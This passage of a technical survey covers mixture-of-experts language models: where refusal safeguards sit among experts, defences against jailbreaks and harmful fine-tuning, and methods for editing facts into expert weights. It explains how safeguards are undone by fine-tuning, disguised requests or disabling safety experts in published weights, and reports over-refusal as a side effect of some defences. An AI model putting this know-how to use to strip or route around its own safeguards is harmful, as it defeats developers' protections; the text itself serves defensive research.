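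| Design | Largest model | Result | Dense model | Ordinary MoE model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monet | 4.1 billion parameters | 0.511 (benchmark average, higher is better) | 0.520 | no matched model |
| MoE-X | 8 experts, based on a 354-million-parameter model | 14.78 (perplexity on web text) | 17.19 | 15.43 |
| Mixture of Wide Experts | 274 million parameters | 2.417 (loss) | 2.452 | 2.22 |

These designs perform as well as dense models or slightly worse. They compare less well with ordinary MoE models, which are what a developer today would otherwise train. The Mixture of Wide Experts loses most of the advantage that MoE has over dense models, although the ordinary MoE model in that comparison had a third more parameters. MoE-X did better than the ordinary model on this text at the larger size but worse at the smaller one (19.42 against 18.36, where lower is better). The nearest comparison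 for Monet is OLMoE, which uses about as many parameters per token as the 1.4-billion-parameter Monet. After the same number of training tokens, OLMoE averaged 0.502 and the better version of Monet averaged 0.478.

None of these designs has come close to the scale of current models. Monet's largest version was trained on 100 billion tokens and has about 1/700 as many parameters as Kimi K3. Lasy and colleagues add that making routing interpretable by using very many experts requires more of them than is efficient for a given amount of computation, so a developer who scaled up such a design would probably give up some efficiency to make the model easier to interpret.

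## Locating refusals among the experts

Refusals are a convenient safeguard to locate because a single reply usually shows whether the model refused. If a few experts produce them, a developer can inspect those experts, freeze them during later training and check whether the router still selects them. But one careless change, such as a customer fine-tuning the model, could then remove the safeguard. If refusals come from many components, damage to a few of them matters less, but the developer has no particular place to look and has to judge the safeguard from the model's replies.

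### Routing and the signal to refuse

One way to search for the experts involved in refusals is to compare how often the router selects each expert on harmful and harmless prompts. Another is to identify which components' additions to the residual stream make a refusal more likely.

The two methods can disagree. Suppose expert A receives 30% of the tokens in harmful prompts and 10% in harmless ones, because it handles the names of chemicals and weapons. It stands out in a routing count even if it has no influence on refusals. Expert B receives 20% of the tokens in both sets, so a routing count misses it, even though some of its neurons respond to harmful intent and push the model towards refusing. A routing count also misses whatever attention and shared experts contribute. *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models* reports that single experts carry part of the refusal signal,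 but that routing counts do not reliably identify them.

### Harmful prompts in Mixtral

*Safety-Oriented Routing Analysis of Mixtral MoE Under Benign and Harmful Prompts* (Siddiky, 2026) compared ten harmful and ten harmless prompts using two scores for each of the 256 experts in Mixtral's 32 layers. The activation score was the share of a layer's selections that went to the expert. The gradient score measured how sensitive the model's prediction error was to the expert's router weights.

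Most experts scored about the same on both sets of prompts. Siddiky classed 216 of the 256 experts as shared by the activation score and 245 by the gradient score, choosing the cut-offs by inspecting the scores. The activation cut-off was a difference of 0.05. For comparison, even routing would give every expert a share of 0.125. With only ten prompts in each set, some of the 40 experts that exceeded the activation cut-off probably did so by chance.

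The scores also pointed to different depths. The router's choices were most concentrated in layers 8 to 15 (counting from 0), while the highest gradient score in the last layer was roughly 100 times that in the first. This rise also occurred for harmless prompts, and eight of the ten experts with the highest gradient scores were the same for both sets of prompts. The high gradient scores in the late layers therefore seem to reflect how much routing there matters for prediction in general, and they provide little evidence about refusals.

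Siddiky then suppressed five experts selected using each score and compared the model's replies to 100 harmful prompts with and without suppression. "Restricted" replies fell from 24 to 14 with the activation score and from 34 to 22 with the gradient score. A reply counted as restricted if the model refused "or otherwise does not meaningfully comply", so muddled or off-topic answers also counted. The unmodified model gave 24 restricted replies in one run and 34 in another, a difference about as large as the effect of suppression.

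The paired replies are more informative. When the experts selected by the activation score were suppressed, 18 replies stopped being restricted and 8 became restricted. If suppression had no effect and changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would happen about 8% of the time. For the gradient score, the split was 15 to 3, which would happen less than 1% of the time. Some of these experts probably affect refusals, although Siddiky reports no comparison with five experts chosen at random. Mixtral also answered most of the harmful prompts before any suppression, so there were few refusals to locate.

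### Models with many small experts

The routing difference is concentrated on fewer experts in models with smaller experts than Mixtral's, such as OLMoE. The entropy comparison showed this for each token's top-choice expert.

Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models*, made a different comparison in OLMoE. They paired plain harmful requests that the model refused with disguised versions that it answered. (A disguise that gets past a model's refusals is called a jailbreak.) Each expert's score was

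Δ = how often it runs on disguised requests − how often it runs on plain ones

Both versions of a request are harmful, so an expert with a high score runs more when the model fails to refuse. Liang and colleagues call such experts "safety-critical". Other researchers use the same term for experts that harmful prompts activate in a model that refuses those prompts, so lists of safety-critical experts from different papers may share few experts.

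The high-scoring experts were partly the same for three quite different kinds of disguise. The overlap between any two sets (the number of experts in both divided by the number in either) was 0.31 to 0.38, against about 0.07 expected by chance. Some of this overlap may come from style, since jailbreaks tend to be long. In the test set that *SEAL* (Meng, Hindriks and colleagues, 2026) used for other models, they were nine times as long as plain requests.

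Which layers contain the high-scoring experts depends on whether the scores are averaged across batches. In individual training batches, 86–96% of the high-scoring experts were in the first four of OLMoE's 16 layers. When Liang and colleagues averaged the scores over all batches before ranking, the top experts were spread almost evenly through the model. Scores in the early layers evidently vary more from batch to batch, which is weak evidence that refusals fail there.

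Some of the safeguard may also be outside the routed experts. Meng and colleagues looked for neurons that respond differently to harmful and harmless prompts in four models with shared experts. Such neurons were 0.63 to 0.89 times as common in the shared experts as in the routed ones. A neuron counted if its difference in response was more than two standard deviations above average. A few neurons would meet that criterion in almost any network, so it is premature to call them all safety neurons. Still, a search confined to routed experts could miss a good deal of the safeguard.

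Safeguards that depend on a few components have generally proved fragile. The defences below address this by protecting the routing, changing more of the experts, or putting the safeguard in a place the developer has chosen.

### Keeping the routing stable during fine-tuning

Companies that sell fine-tuning as a service train a model on the customer's examples. A small number of harmful examples can undo its refusals, and harmless ones sometimes weaken them too. Kim, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Defending MoE LLMs against Harmful Fine-Tuning via Safety Routing Alignment*, measured what this does to routing. For each harmful instruction they compared the router's probabilities before and after fine-tuning:

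drift = Σ pᵢ · log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the original model's probability for expert i and qᵢ is the fine-tuned model's. This quantity, the KL divergence, is zero when the two sets of probabilities match. If the original router gives two experts 0.7 and 0.3, changing them to 0.5 and 0.5 gives a drift of 0.08, and changing them to 0.1 and 0.9 gives 1.03.

In three MoE models, drift grew as fine-tuning went on, even with 5,500 harmless examples, and the share of harmful replies rose with it. Kim and colleagues therefore added the drift to the training objective:

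L = L(task) + average drift over 100 harmful instructions and all layers

L(task) is the ordinary error in predicting the next token. To save computation, SafeMoE trains on the task as usual and reduces the drift in a separate round of updates, by default once per pass through the data. It needs only the original router's probabilities for the harmful instructions, not model answers to them.

In the harshest test, Kim and colleagues fine-tuned five models on 500 harmful examples and no other data. The table shows the percentage of replies to harmful requests that a classifier labelled unsafe.

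| Model | Before fine-tuning | After ordinary fine-tuning | After fine-tuning with SafeMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 2 | 84 | 7 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1 | 67 | 4 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 2 | 83 | 2 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 7 | 79 | 3 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 7 | 78 | 8 |

SafeMoE had little effect on task accuracy or training time. When three smaller models learned a real task from data that also contained harmful examples, their accuracy on the task stayed within one point of ordinary fine-tuning. Training OLMoE took about 2% longer. On a test of general knowledge, the five models in the table scored between 0.3 points lower and 11.9 points higher with SafeMoE than with ordinary fine-tuning, but gpt-oss-20b still fell from 85.4 before fine-tuning to 79.6 after fine-tuning with SafeMoE.

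These results are better evidence that routing matters than the correlation with drift is, but they don't isolate the router's effect. The router computes its probabilities from the residual stream, so training that holds them steady also limits how much the residual stream can change, and every other component reads from it too. In OLMoE, applying the penalty to only the upper eight layers worked about as well as applying it to all 16.

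SafeMoE protects a model only if whoever does the fine-tuning chooses to use the method. A company can use it when fine-tuning on its own servers, but cannot make people who download the weights use it.

### Changing the experts as well as the route

Stable routing also preserves the original model's weaknesses, so a model that already answers jailbreak requests has to learn new refusals. When Liang and colleagues tried SafeMoE on OLMoE, the share of harmless replies to the three kinds of jailbreak rose only from 0.47 to 0.53, from 0.10 to 0.18 and from 0.24 to 0.30.

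The usual way to teach a model to refuse disguised harmful requests is to fine-tune all its parameters on examples of refusals. Liang and colleagues argue that an MoE model can take a shortcut, in which the router learns to send these requests to experts that already tend to refuse, and the experts that used to answer them stay as they were. To test this, they fine-tuned OLMoE in the usual way and then forced it to use the original model's routing while it read each prompt. The share of harmless replies fell from 0.99–1.00 to 0.54–0.61. Between about a quarter and a half of the improvement remained, depending on the jailbreak, so the rest seems to have depended on the changed routing. The original routing also combines the retrained experts in ways that did not occur during training, which could account for part of the fall.

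Their own method, RASA, alternates between two steps. In one, it freezes the router and trains only the experts with the highest Δ, 10–15% of those in each layer, to refuse the disguised requests:

L(experts) = −Σ log P(next token of the refusal | request and refusal so far)

In the other, it freezes the experts and trains the router to treat a disguised request like the plain version that the model refuses:

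L(router) = average over layers of KL(plain routing ‖ disguised routing)

The table gives results after training on all three kinds of jailbreak. All scores run from 0 to 1.

| Measure | OLMoE, before → after | Qwen3-30B-A3B, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless replies, jailbreak type 1 | 0.47 → 1.00 | 0.04 → 1.00 |
| Harmless replies, jailbreak type 2 | 0.10 → 1.00 | 0.04 → 1.00 |
| Harmless replies, jailbreak type 3 | 0.24 → 0.98 | 0.09 → 1.00 |
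| Academic knowledge (MMLU) | 0.38 → 0.42 | 0.74 → 0.81 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.62 → 0.71 | 0.94 → 0.92 |
| Harmless questions refused (XSTest) | 0.17 → 0.24 | 0.05 → 0.24 |

The main drawback is over-refusal. XSTest includes harmless questions that sound dangerous, and Qwen3's refusal rate on them rose from one in twenty to almost one in four. On Mixtral, RASA raised the share of harmless replies to at least 0.97, changed the two ability scores by no more than 0.02 and left over-refusal at about 0.19.

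After RASA, OLMoE still gave harmless replies 94–96% of the time when its original routing was restored. This test favours RASA, which trains its experts with the router frozen. The comparison model was also badly impaired. After ordinary fine-tuning on one kind of jailbreak, OLMoE scored about 0.01 in school mathematics and refused almost every harmless question on XSTest. Gentler fine-tuning might have relied less on rerouting.

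Protection was also narrower than the table suggests. When Qwen3 was trained on only one kind of jailbreak, it gave harmless replies to the other two between 0% and 50% of the time. Against an automated attacker that adapted over several turns, OLMoE's replies were harmless 20% of the time, or 45–55% with a version of RASA made for conversations.

Liang and colleagues then tested whether they had chosen the right experts. Returning the chosen experts to their original weights cut the rate of harmless replies from 1.00 to 0.31, while doing the same to randomly chosen experts cut it only to 0.92. A gap was expected, since RASA had trained only the chosen experts. In a more revealing experiment, they applied the same training to random experts from the start. The model learned to refuse the jailbreak in its training data just as well, but its refusal rate on harmless questions was 0.22 to 0.72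 higher than with RASA's choice. Liang and colleagues attribute the success of random experts to disturbed routing. A simpler explanation is that many experts can learn to produce refusals, and that the choice of experts mainly determines the side effects. If so, developers have some freedom in where to put the safeguard.

### Training the expert that always runs

The shared expert is an obvious candidate, because the router cannot bypass it. Meng and colleagues attached small trainable matrices to the shared experts of four models and left all other parameters alone. The additions amounted to at most 0.25% of each model's parameters. The training data were 41,251 pairs of replies, one safe and one unsafe, and the objective was

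L = −log σ(β · [a(safe) − a(unsafe)])

where a(reply) is the logarithm of the reply's probability under the model in training divided by its probability under the original model. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant, here 0.1. The loss falls as the safe reply becomes more likely relative to the unsafe one.

The table shows the percentage of harmful requests each model complied with, before and after this training. For the fourth column, Meng and colleagues also fine-tuned both versions on 300 harmful examples. Ability is an average over five benchmarks.

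| Model | Plain requests | Jailbreaks | After harmful fine-tuning | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 27.5 → 15.6 | 66.4 → 57.5 | 86.9 → 74.3 | 49.9 → 49.5 |
| DeepSeekMoE-16B | 61.3 → 8.5 | 70.1 → 46.8 | 94.1 → 86.5 | 43.9 → 43.4 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 20.7 → 2.4 | 53.6 → 33.8 | 77.8 → 48.9 | 61.5 → 60.8 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 5.8 → 1.1 | 31.9 → 24.0 | 53.2 → 47.1 | 69.6 → 69.2 |

Plain harmful requests became much less likely to succeed, and ability fell by less than one point, though none of the five benchmarks measures over-refusal. The gains against jailbreaks and harmful fine-tuning were smaller. A variant that also discourages changes to the existing safety neurons did better after harmful fine-tuning on Qwen3.5 (33.8%) but worse on GLM (58.5%). Fine-tuning can still train the routed experts and attention to outweigh the shared expert.

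### Adding safety experts to a dense model

A dense model has no experts, so Sun, Yu and colleagues (2025) added them in *UpSafe°C*. They trained a simple classifier for every layer to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones using the last token's vector, then picked the three layers with the lowest classification error. In Llama-3.1-8B these were layers 13, 17 and 18. In each chosen layer, they kept the original feed-forward block as a general expert, made three copies of it to serve as safety experts, and added a router that selects two of the four.

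Training has two stages. In the first, the general expert is off, and the safety experts and router learn from 1,000 harmful requests with safe replies. The objective is the next-token error plus a small penalty that balances the load among the safety experts. In the second, all experts are frozen, and the router alone learns from the same requests and 915 harmless ones:

L = L(next token) − 0.1 · [y · log p(safety) + (1 − y) · log p(general)]

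The value of y is 1 for a harmful request, which rewards a high total probability for the safety experts, and 0 for a harmless one, which rewards the general expert.

Sun and colleagues tested six models, four of which are in the table. All figures are percentages, before and after.

| Model | Safe replies, average of four tests | General ability | Harmless questions answered (XSTest) |
|---|---|---|---|
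| Qwen2.5-7B | 78.6 → 91.6 | 60.4 → 61.0 | 96.4 → 82.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.8 → 92.6 | 60.2 → 60.4 | 93.6 → 94.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 84.9 → 93.8 | 65.3 → 64.2 | 96.8 → 90.8 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 54.5 → 89.8 | 70.7 → 75.3 | 86.4 → 74.4 |

The label "safe" is lenient because it covers every reply that a language model rated below 5 on a harm scale of 1 to 5. General ability barely changed in the three ordinary chat models, but two of them became noticeably more likely to refuse harmless questions. The extra experts made Llama-3.1-8B about 20% larger and raised its computation by 7%.

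Because the developer now knows where the safeguard is, they can protect it by freezing that part of the model during fine-tuning. Sun and colleagues froze the safety experts and routers in Llama, then fine-tuned it on a mixture of nine parts mathematics to one part harmful examples. The share of jailbreak attempts that received safe replies fell from 90.8% to 76.8%. In a version with ordinary safety training and nothing frozen, it fell from 77.6% to 33.6%.

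The developer can also adjust the safeguard without retraining. A setting called the safety temperature, between 0 and 1, shifts the router's scores towards the safety experts or the general one. At 0, the model behaves like the original. In a distilled reasoning model, raising the setting from 0.5 to 0.8 increased the share of safe replies to jailbreaks from 70.4% to 86.4% but reduced the share of harmless questions answered from 82.8% to 79.2%.

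Knowing where the safety experts are makes the safeguard easy to inspect but also easy to disable. A developer can check the router's scores to see whether these experts are running, and can compare their weights with a saved copy. A company that hosts the model can prevent users from changing which experts run, but if it publishes the weights, anyone who downloads them can make that change.

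## Editing single facts in a mixture-of-experts model

Correcting a single fact is a smaller job than teaching a model to refuse harmful requests, which takes many training examples because those requests vary so much. If a model outputs the wrong owner for a product, an editor can calculate a change to a few weight matrices that makes it output the right one. Researchers developed this calculation for dense models between 2022 and 2024, and the methods for MoE models start from it.

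### Editing a dense model

In a feed-forward layer, the neurons' activations form a vector k, and an output matrix W turns k into the layer's output. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, treated W as a memory that maps keys to values. (Their key is the whole vector of activations, whereas Geva and colleagues gave each neuron its own key.)

Their method, ROME, established the locate-then-edit approach. To locate facts, they ran GPT-2 XL on 1,000 factual statements with noise added to the subject's name, then restored one internal state at a time to see which ones brought back the right answer. At the last token of the name, restoring a middle feed-forward layer raised the answer's probability by up to 6.6 percentage points on average, compared with 1.6 for attention.

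The edit itself has three steps. ROME records the layer's activations at that token, averaged over 50 short random prefixes, to get the key k. It then searches for a value v*, a layer output that would make the model predict the new answer without changing its general description of the subject. Finally, it adds a change Δ to W so that k now maps to v*. In simplified form,

Δ = (v* − Wk) kᵀ / (kᵀk)

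The full formula also corrects for the fact that ordinary text uses some directions much more than others.

This change also moves the output for any other key x by (v* − Wk) times (k · x)/(k · k). If k is (1, 1), the output for (1, −1) stays the same, but the output for (1, 0) moves by half as much as the output for k. An edit therefore also affects facts whose keys are not orthogonal to the edited one, and the damage builds up over many edits.

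MEMIT, ROME's successor, spreads the change over several layers and edits many facts together, up to 10,000 according to *Editing Common Sense in Transformers* (2023). The new keys and values go into matrices K₁ and V₁, and the keys of about 100,000 facts to be kept go into K₀. MEMIT then finds the Δ that minimises

‖(W + Δ)K₁ − V₁‖² + ‖ΔK₀‖²

The first term is the error on the new facts, and the second is the disturbance to the kept facts. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, removed the trade-off between them by allowing only changes of the form ΔP, where P is a projection matrix that removes from any key the directions spanned by the kept keys K₀. Because PK₀ is close to zero, such a change hardly affects the kept facts.

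### Scoring an edit

Most tests use CounterFact, a set of deliberately false edits, such as changing the owner of Bing Videos from Microsoft to Google. Researchers usually report three scores:

- Efficacy is the share of edits after which the model gives "Google" a higher probability than "Microsoft" on the prompt used for the edit.
- Generalisation is the same share on reworded prompts.
- Specificity is the share of prompts about related subjects, such as OneDrive, on which "Microsoft" is still more probable than "Google".

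A model that chose between the two names at random would score 50 on all three. Another set, ZsRE, is stricter about new facts, because the new answer must be the model's top prediction.

Fang and colleagues made 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3 8B, a dense model, in batches of 100.

| Method | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 7.9 | 10.6 | 89.5 |
| ROME | 64.4 | 61.4 | 49.4 |
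| MEMIT | 65.7 | 64.7 | 51.6 |
| AlphaEdit | 98.9 | 94.2 | 67.9 |

The advantage depends on the model. On the older GPT-J, MEMIT's efficacy was already 98.6, and AlphaEdit's was 99.8.

Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, got nearly the same three scores for AlphaEdit at 2,000 edits. At 5,000 edits, efficacy was 48 to 49 in all four models they tested, no better than chance. GPT-J was back at 98 after 10,000 edits, but they could not tell whether the recovery was real. AlphaEdit also failed on two newer models, Phi-3 and Gemma 2. Gemma 2 rescales the feed-forward layer's output before adding it to the residual stream, which probably breaks the method's assumption that a change to W reaches the residual stream unaltered.

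They also found that edited models wrote incoherent text even when the three scores looked normal. They could not tell whether the edits or a fault in the published code caused this. Either way, the three scores compare the probabilities of short answers, so they can miss serious damage to a model's writing.

### What experts add to the problem

An MoE layer has an output matrix for each expert, whereas a dense layer has only one. Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, adapted the restoration experiment to measure what single experts contribute. They chose a layer and an expert using 128 facts and tested them on 128 others, with the routing held fixed. In the base version of Qwen3-30B-A3B, one expert in layer 44 accounted for 51% of the recovery produced by restoring the whole layer. Substituting that expert's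 output from a different fact did not help, so its contribution was specific to the fact. In Mixtral, the selected expert helped less than the other experts running in the same layer, but the two experts chosen by the router helped more as a pair than other pairs did.

An editing method that changed only one expert might therefore partly work in Qwen3 but fail in Mixtral. Lu and colleagues considered only experts that ran for at least half of the facts in the first set, so the Qwen3 expert is not a store for any particular fact. They also restored activations at the end of the prompt, where the model is about to answer, whereas editing methods usually target the layers that process the subject's name.

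The gate weights complicate the calculation further. In the first section's example, experts A and B have weights of 0.73 and 0.27. To shift the layer's output by one unit through B alone, an editor must shift B's output by 1/0.27, or about 3.7 units. On another prompt, where B has a weight of 0.8, the same edit shifts the layer's output by about 3 units. If the router does not choose B, the edit has no effect.

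An edit can also change which experts run later, because it changes the residual stream and later routers read from that stream. A router scores expert n by multiplying its input u by a vector eₙ, so a change δu in the input changes the score by

δsₙ = eₙ · δu

Suppose expert B, with a score of 1.0, takes the last place in the selection ahead of expert C, with 0.9. An edit that raises C's score by 0.2 replaces B with C, a change called routing shift. According to *Is Retraining-Free Enough?* (2026), editing experts most commonly changes part of the selection, and in the worst case all of it.

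### How MoEEdit calculates a change

Gu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MoEEdit*, treated all the experts in a layer as one least-squares problem. For fact i, let kᵢₙ be the key in expert n, gᵢₙ its gate weight and vᵢ the output that the whole layer should produce. With Wₙ for the expert's output matrix, the method looks for the changes Δₙ that minimise

Σ(edited facts) ‖Σₙ gᵢₙ(Wₙ + Δₙ)kᵢₙ − vᵢ‖² + Σ(kept facts) ‖Σₙ gᵢₙΔₙkᵢₙ‖² + λ Σₙ ‖Δₙ‖²

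The first two terms match MEMIT's, except that they add up the weighted outputs of all the experts. The third term discourages large changes, with a strength set by the constant λ, and so spreads an edit among the experts. To shift the output by one unit in the example above, with keys of equal length and a small λ, the best solution shifts A by about 1.2 units and B by 0.45. These shifts are much smaller than the 3.7 units needed when only B is edited.

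Next, to protect the kept facts, Gu and colleagues used 100,000 samples to calculate a separate projection matrix Pₙ for each expert, since each handles different tokens. The matrix keeps only the directions that the expert's keys rarely use. They then wrote each expert's change as Δₙ = Δ̂ₙPₙ and solved for Δ̂ₙ.

Suppose the keys of all the kept facts lie along the first of two axes. The projection turns an edited fact's key from (3, 4) into (0, 4), so the edit depends only on the second number. That number is zero for the kept facts, so the edit doesn't change their outputs, and later routers receive the same input as before. The method can't edit a fact whose key is (3, 0), because the projection turns that key into (0, 0).

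Since the projection takes care of the kept facts, their term drops out of the objective:

Σ(edited facts) ‖Σₙ gᵢₙ(Wₙkᵢₙ + Δ̂ₙk̃ᵢₙ) − vᵢ‖² + λ Σₙ ‖Δ̂ₙ‖², where k̃ᵢₙ = Pₙkᵢₙ

The routing guarantee does not extend to the edited facts, because their outputs have to change.

Solving for all experts together in the obvious way is expensive. If each of 128 experts had 1,000 neurons, the calculation would have to invert a matrix with 128,000 rows and columns. MoEEdit instead updates one expert at a time and holds the others fixed. For expert n, it computes the error that remains for each edited fact,

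rᵢ = vᵢ − Σₗ gᵢₗWₗkᵢₗ − Σ(l ≠ n) gᵢₗΔ̂ₗk̃ᵢₗ

and then the change that best removes it:

Δ̂ₙ = (Σᵢ gᵢₙ rᵢ k̃ᵢₙᵀ)(Σᵢ gᵢₙ² k̃ᵢₙk̃ᵢₙᵀ + λI)⁻¹

(The published formula omits expert n's original output from rᵢ, seemingly by mistake, since the objective includes it.) The matrix to invert now has only 1,000 rows and columns. After updating every expert that the edited facts use, the method starts again, because each update changes the error left for the others. Repeated passes approach the problem's single best solution. Gu and colleagues used four passes on Qwen3-30B-A3B and ten on gpt-oss-20b.

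### The test with 1,000 edits

They made 1,000 edits in batches of 50, changing layers 3 to 7 in Qwen3 and layer 5 in gpt-oss-20b. The table gives efficacy, generalisation and specificity on CounterFact, in that order.

| Method | Qwen3-30B-A3B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 13.3 / 15.1 / 84.5 | 11.8 / 14.7 / 84.5 |
| Fine-tuning | 80.7 / 64.0 / 41.4 | 83.4 / 58.4 / 55.7 |
| Fine-tuning with limited weight changes | 82.4 / 22.8 / 71.5 | 73.8 / 43.1 / 59.8 |
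| AdaLoRA (trains small added matrices) | 51.9 / 49.8 / 48.1 | 62.4 / 55.0 / 43.7 |
| UnKE (an editor for dense models) | 89.3 / 82.9 / 48.2 | 78.0 / 44.4 / 73.9 |
| MoEEdit | 99.3 / 94.1 / 81.0 | 95.9 / 44.1 / 81.1 |

On Qwen3, MoEEdit inserted nearly every false fact and reduced specificity by only 3.5 points. On ZsRE, it raised efficacy from 41.3 to 84.5 and generalisation from 40.5 to 78.0.

These results do not show that experts make facts easier to edit. When Suresh and Hariharan applied AlphaEdit to Qwen2.5-3B, a small dense model, it scored 99.8, 88.8 and 80.0 after twice as many edits, and specificity fell by only 4 points. The comparison is rough because the models differ in size and generation, but it suggests MoEEdit mainly brings MoE models up to the level dense models had already reached.

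The edited gpt-oss-20b preferred the new answer on fewer than half of the reworded prompts. Fine-tuning and AdaLoRA generalised better, scoring 58.4 and 55.0. However, a model can score about 50 by losing its preference for either answer, and the low specificity of both methods suggests that this partly happened.

MoEEdit's generalisation was even lower, at 38.8, when Maksimov, Aletov and colleagues (2026) reran the method on layers 3 to 5 in *Scalable Knowledge Editing for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs via Tensor-Structured Updates*, so editing only one layer doesn't seem to explain its weak result. The type of rewording may matter more. On ZsRE, which rephrases a question without adding much, MoEEdit's generalisation on the same model was 68.4, even though the new answer had to rank first. CounterFact often puts unrelated text before the subject, which could change the key or lead the router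 to choose different experts. Comparing the experts chosen for a prompt and for its rewordings would help settle this, but neither team reports that comparison.

### Measuring routing shift

Routing similarity is the overlap between the sets of experts chosen for a token before and after editing:

similarity = |before ∩ after| / |before ∪ after|

Qwen3-30B-A3B chooses eight experts per token. If seven stay the same, the two sets contain nine different experts in total, and the similarity is 7/9, or 0.78. If six stay the same, it is 6/10, or 0.60. Replacing an expert with a tiny gate weight lowers the similarity as much as replacing one with a large weight.

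Gu and colleagues averaged this score over layers 11 to 40 of Qwen3, in groups of ten, and multiplied by 100. On the edited facts, MoEEdit scored 87 to 90, about what would result if half the tokens had one expert replaced and the rest had none. The other methods scored between 17 and 54, equivalent to keeping roughly two to six of the eight experts. Scores on facts outside the edited set were almost the same.

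The methods also differ in how much they change the weights and in how many layers they change, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the projection. A better test is to compare MoEEdit with and without the projection. Without it, MoEEdit scored about 73, so the projection made routing noticeably steadier, but MoEEdit disturbed routing less than the other methods even without it. Gu and colleagues do not report efficacy, generalisation or specificity for the version without the projection, so we cannot tell from this experiment whether steadier routing led to better edits.

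### A faster editor with less stable routing

Maksimov and colleagues developed an alternative called MoTE in May 2026. It stacks the output matrices of all experts in a layer into a three-dimensional table, or tensor, with one axis for experts and two for the rows and columns of their matrices. Experts trained together are likely to share patterns, so MoTE extracts the main patterns along each axis and builds every change from them:

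Δⱼ = U(out) · (Σₐ U(expert)[j, a] · Gₐ) · U(in)ᵀ · Pⱼ

The three U matrices hold the patterns and stay fixed, so MoTE only has to find the small matrices Gₐ. All experts share these matrices, and the entries of U(expert) determine how much expert j receives of each. Pⱼ is the same kind of projection that MoEEdit uses.

Most of the speed comes from two other choices. First, MoTE uses an algebraic identity to replace the huge matrix with one that has one row and column per edit in the batch, so 50 edits require inverting only a 50 × 50 matrix. This smaller matrix also weakens Gu and colleagues' argument that solving for all experts at once is impractical. Second, MoTE solves the problem only for the last edited layer and applies scaled-down versions of the solution to the earlier ones.

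The table compares both methods on 1,000 CounterFact edits. Routing similarity is measured on the edited facts. The times exclude the search for the target outputs vᵢ, which both methods need, so the saving over a whole editing run is smaller than the table shows.

| Model | Method | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity | Routing similarity | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | MoEEdit | 97.9 | 86.5 | 83.5 | 87–90 | 477 |
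| Qwen3-30B-A3B | MoTE | 97.0 | 82.6 | 79.6 | 60–74 | 77 |
| gpt-oss-20b | MoEEdit | 96.9 | 38.8 | 80.9 | 76–81 | 469 |
| gpt-oss-20b | MoTE | 94.6 | 37.6 | 81.9 | 69–75 | 89 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | MoEEdit | 93.4 | 78.6 | 78.0 | 77–83 | 717 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | MoTE | 89.2 | 68.4 | 75.3 | 70–77 | 113 |

MoTE is five to six times as fast as MoEEdit and usually a little less accurate. On Qwen3, its generalisation score is 3.9 points lower. A gap of a few points may not mean much, because MoEEdit's score on that model fell by 7.6 points between the original study and this rerun, which used a later release of the model. The shared patterns help on the Qwen models. A version without them was almost as fast and scored 69.7 for generalisation on Qwen3 and 54.4 on Qwen3.6. The patterns did not help on gpt-oss-20b, where the version without them scored 40.6.

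### Does a good edit need stable routing?

MoTE's results suggest that an edit can succeed without much routing stability, which Gu and colleagues describe as central to editing MoE models. On Qwen3, MoTE's routing similarity was 16 to 27 points below MoEEdit's, yet its efficacy was only 0.9 points lower. On Qwen3.6, the two methods differed by only about 6 points in routing similarity but by 10 points in generalisation. If routing shift were the main cause of poor edits, the larger loss of stability should have come with the larger loss of quality.

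Removing the projection from MoTE left efficacy, generalisation and specificity between 48 and 52 on all three models, so the edited models were effectively guessing. On gpt-oss-20b, generalisation rose from 37.6 to 50.9 as a result. MoTE clearly needs the projection, but the projection protects both the routing and the outputs for kept facts, and losing either protection could have caused the damage.

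Forcing the edited model to use its original routing could show whether the drop in scores comes from routing shift or from damage to the edited weights. The scores would recover in the first case and stay near 50 in the second. Liang and colleagues did this with refusals, but neither editing study tried it.

### What the tests left out

Gu and colleagues did not compare MoEEdit with its closest relatives, such as versions of ROME, MEMIT or AlphaEdit adapted to experts, so its large lead is over fine-tuning methods and one editor designed for longer passages of text. Maksimov and colleagues partly filled this gap by testing two MEMIT-style variants, which were less accurate overall than MoEEdit. Neither team compared its method with keeping corrections in an outside store, or with editing only the expert with the largest gate weight, a simple baseline that would show whether the joint calculation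 is worth the extra work.

Both studies also stopped at 1,000 edits and reported no measure of general ability or of the quality of longer text. In dense models, AlphaEdit broke down at some point between 2,000 and 5,000 edits, and incoherent writing occurred alongside good scores. MoEEdit and MoTE use the same kind of projection, so they could have similar limits. Neither study tested questions that depend on an edited fact, such as who runs the company that now supposedly owns Bing Videos.

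### From facts to safeguards

Neither team edited a safeguard, and Fang and colleagues mention safety only as a possible future use of their projection. These editing methods map a key, taken from the subject's name, to a short answer. They do not suit safeguards well, because a model has to refuse any number of requests that may share no words, so there is no single key to collect. In *Steering MoE LLMs via Expert (De)Activation*, Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2026) changed safety behaviour by switching selected experts on or off while the model ran, without editing the weights.

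Editing facts may still weaken safeguards by accident. Suresh and Hariharan ran XSTest on their edited models, scoring both refusals of unsafe requests and answers to harmless ones. Llama 3 8B's score held steady until about 5,000 edits, then dropped sharply. Kim and colleagues found that harmful replies from MoE models became more common as fine-tuning changed the routing of harmful requests. Stable routing might therefore matter for refusals even where it has little effect on the edited facts. Neither MoE editing study measured refusals before and after its edits, although the test would need only a few hundred prompts.

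## Training a model with removable parts from the start

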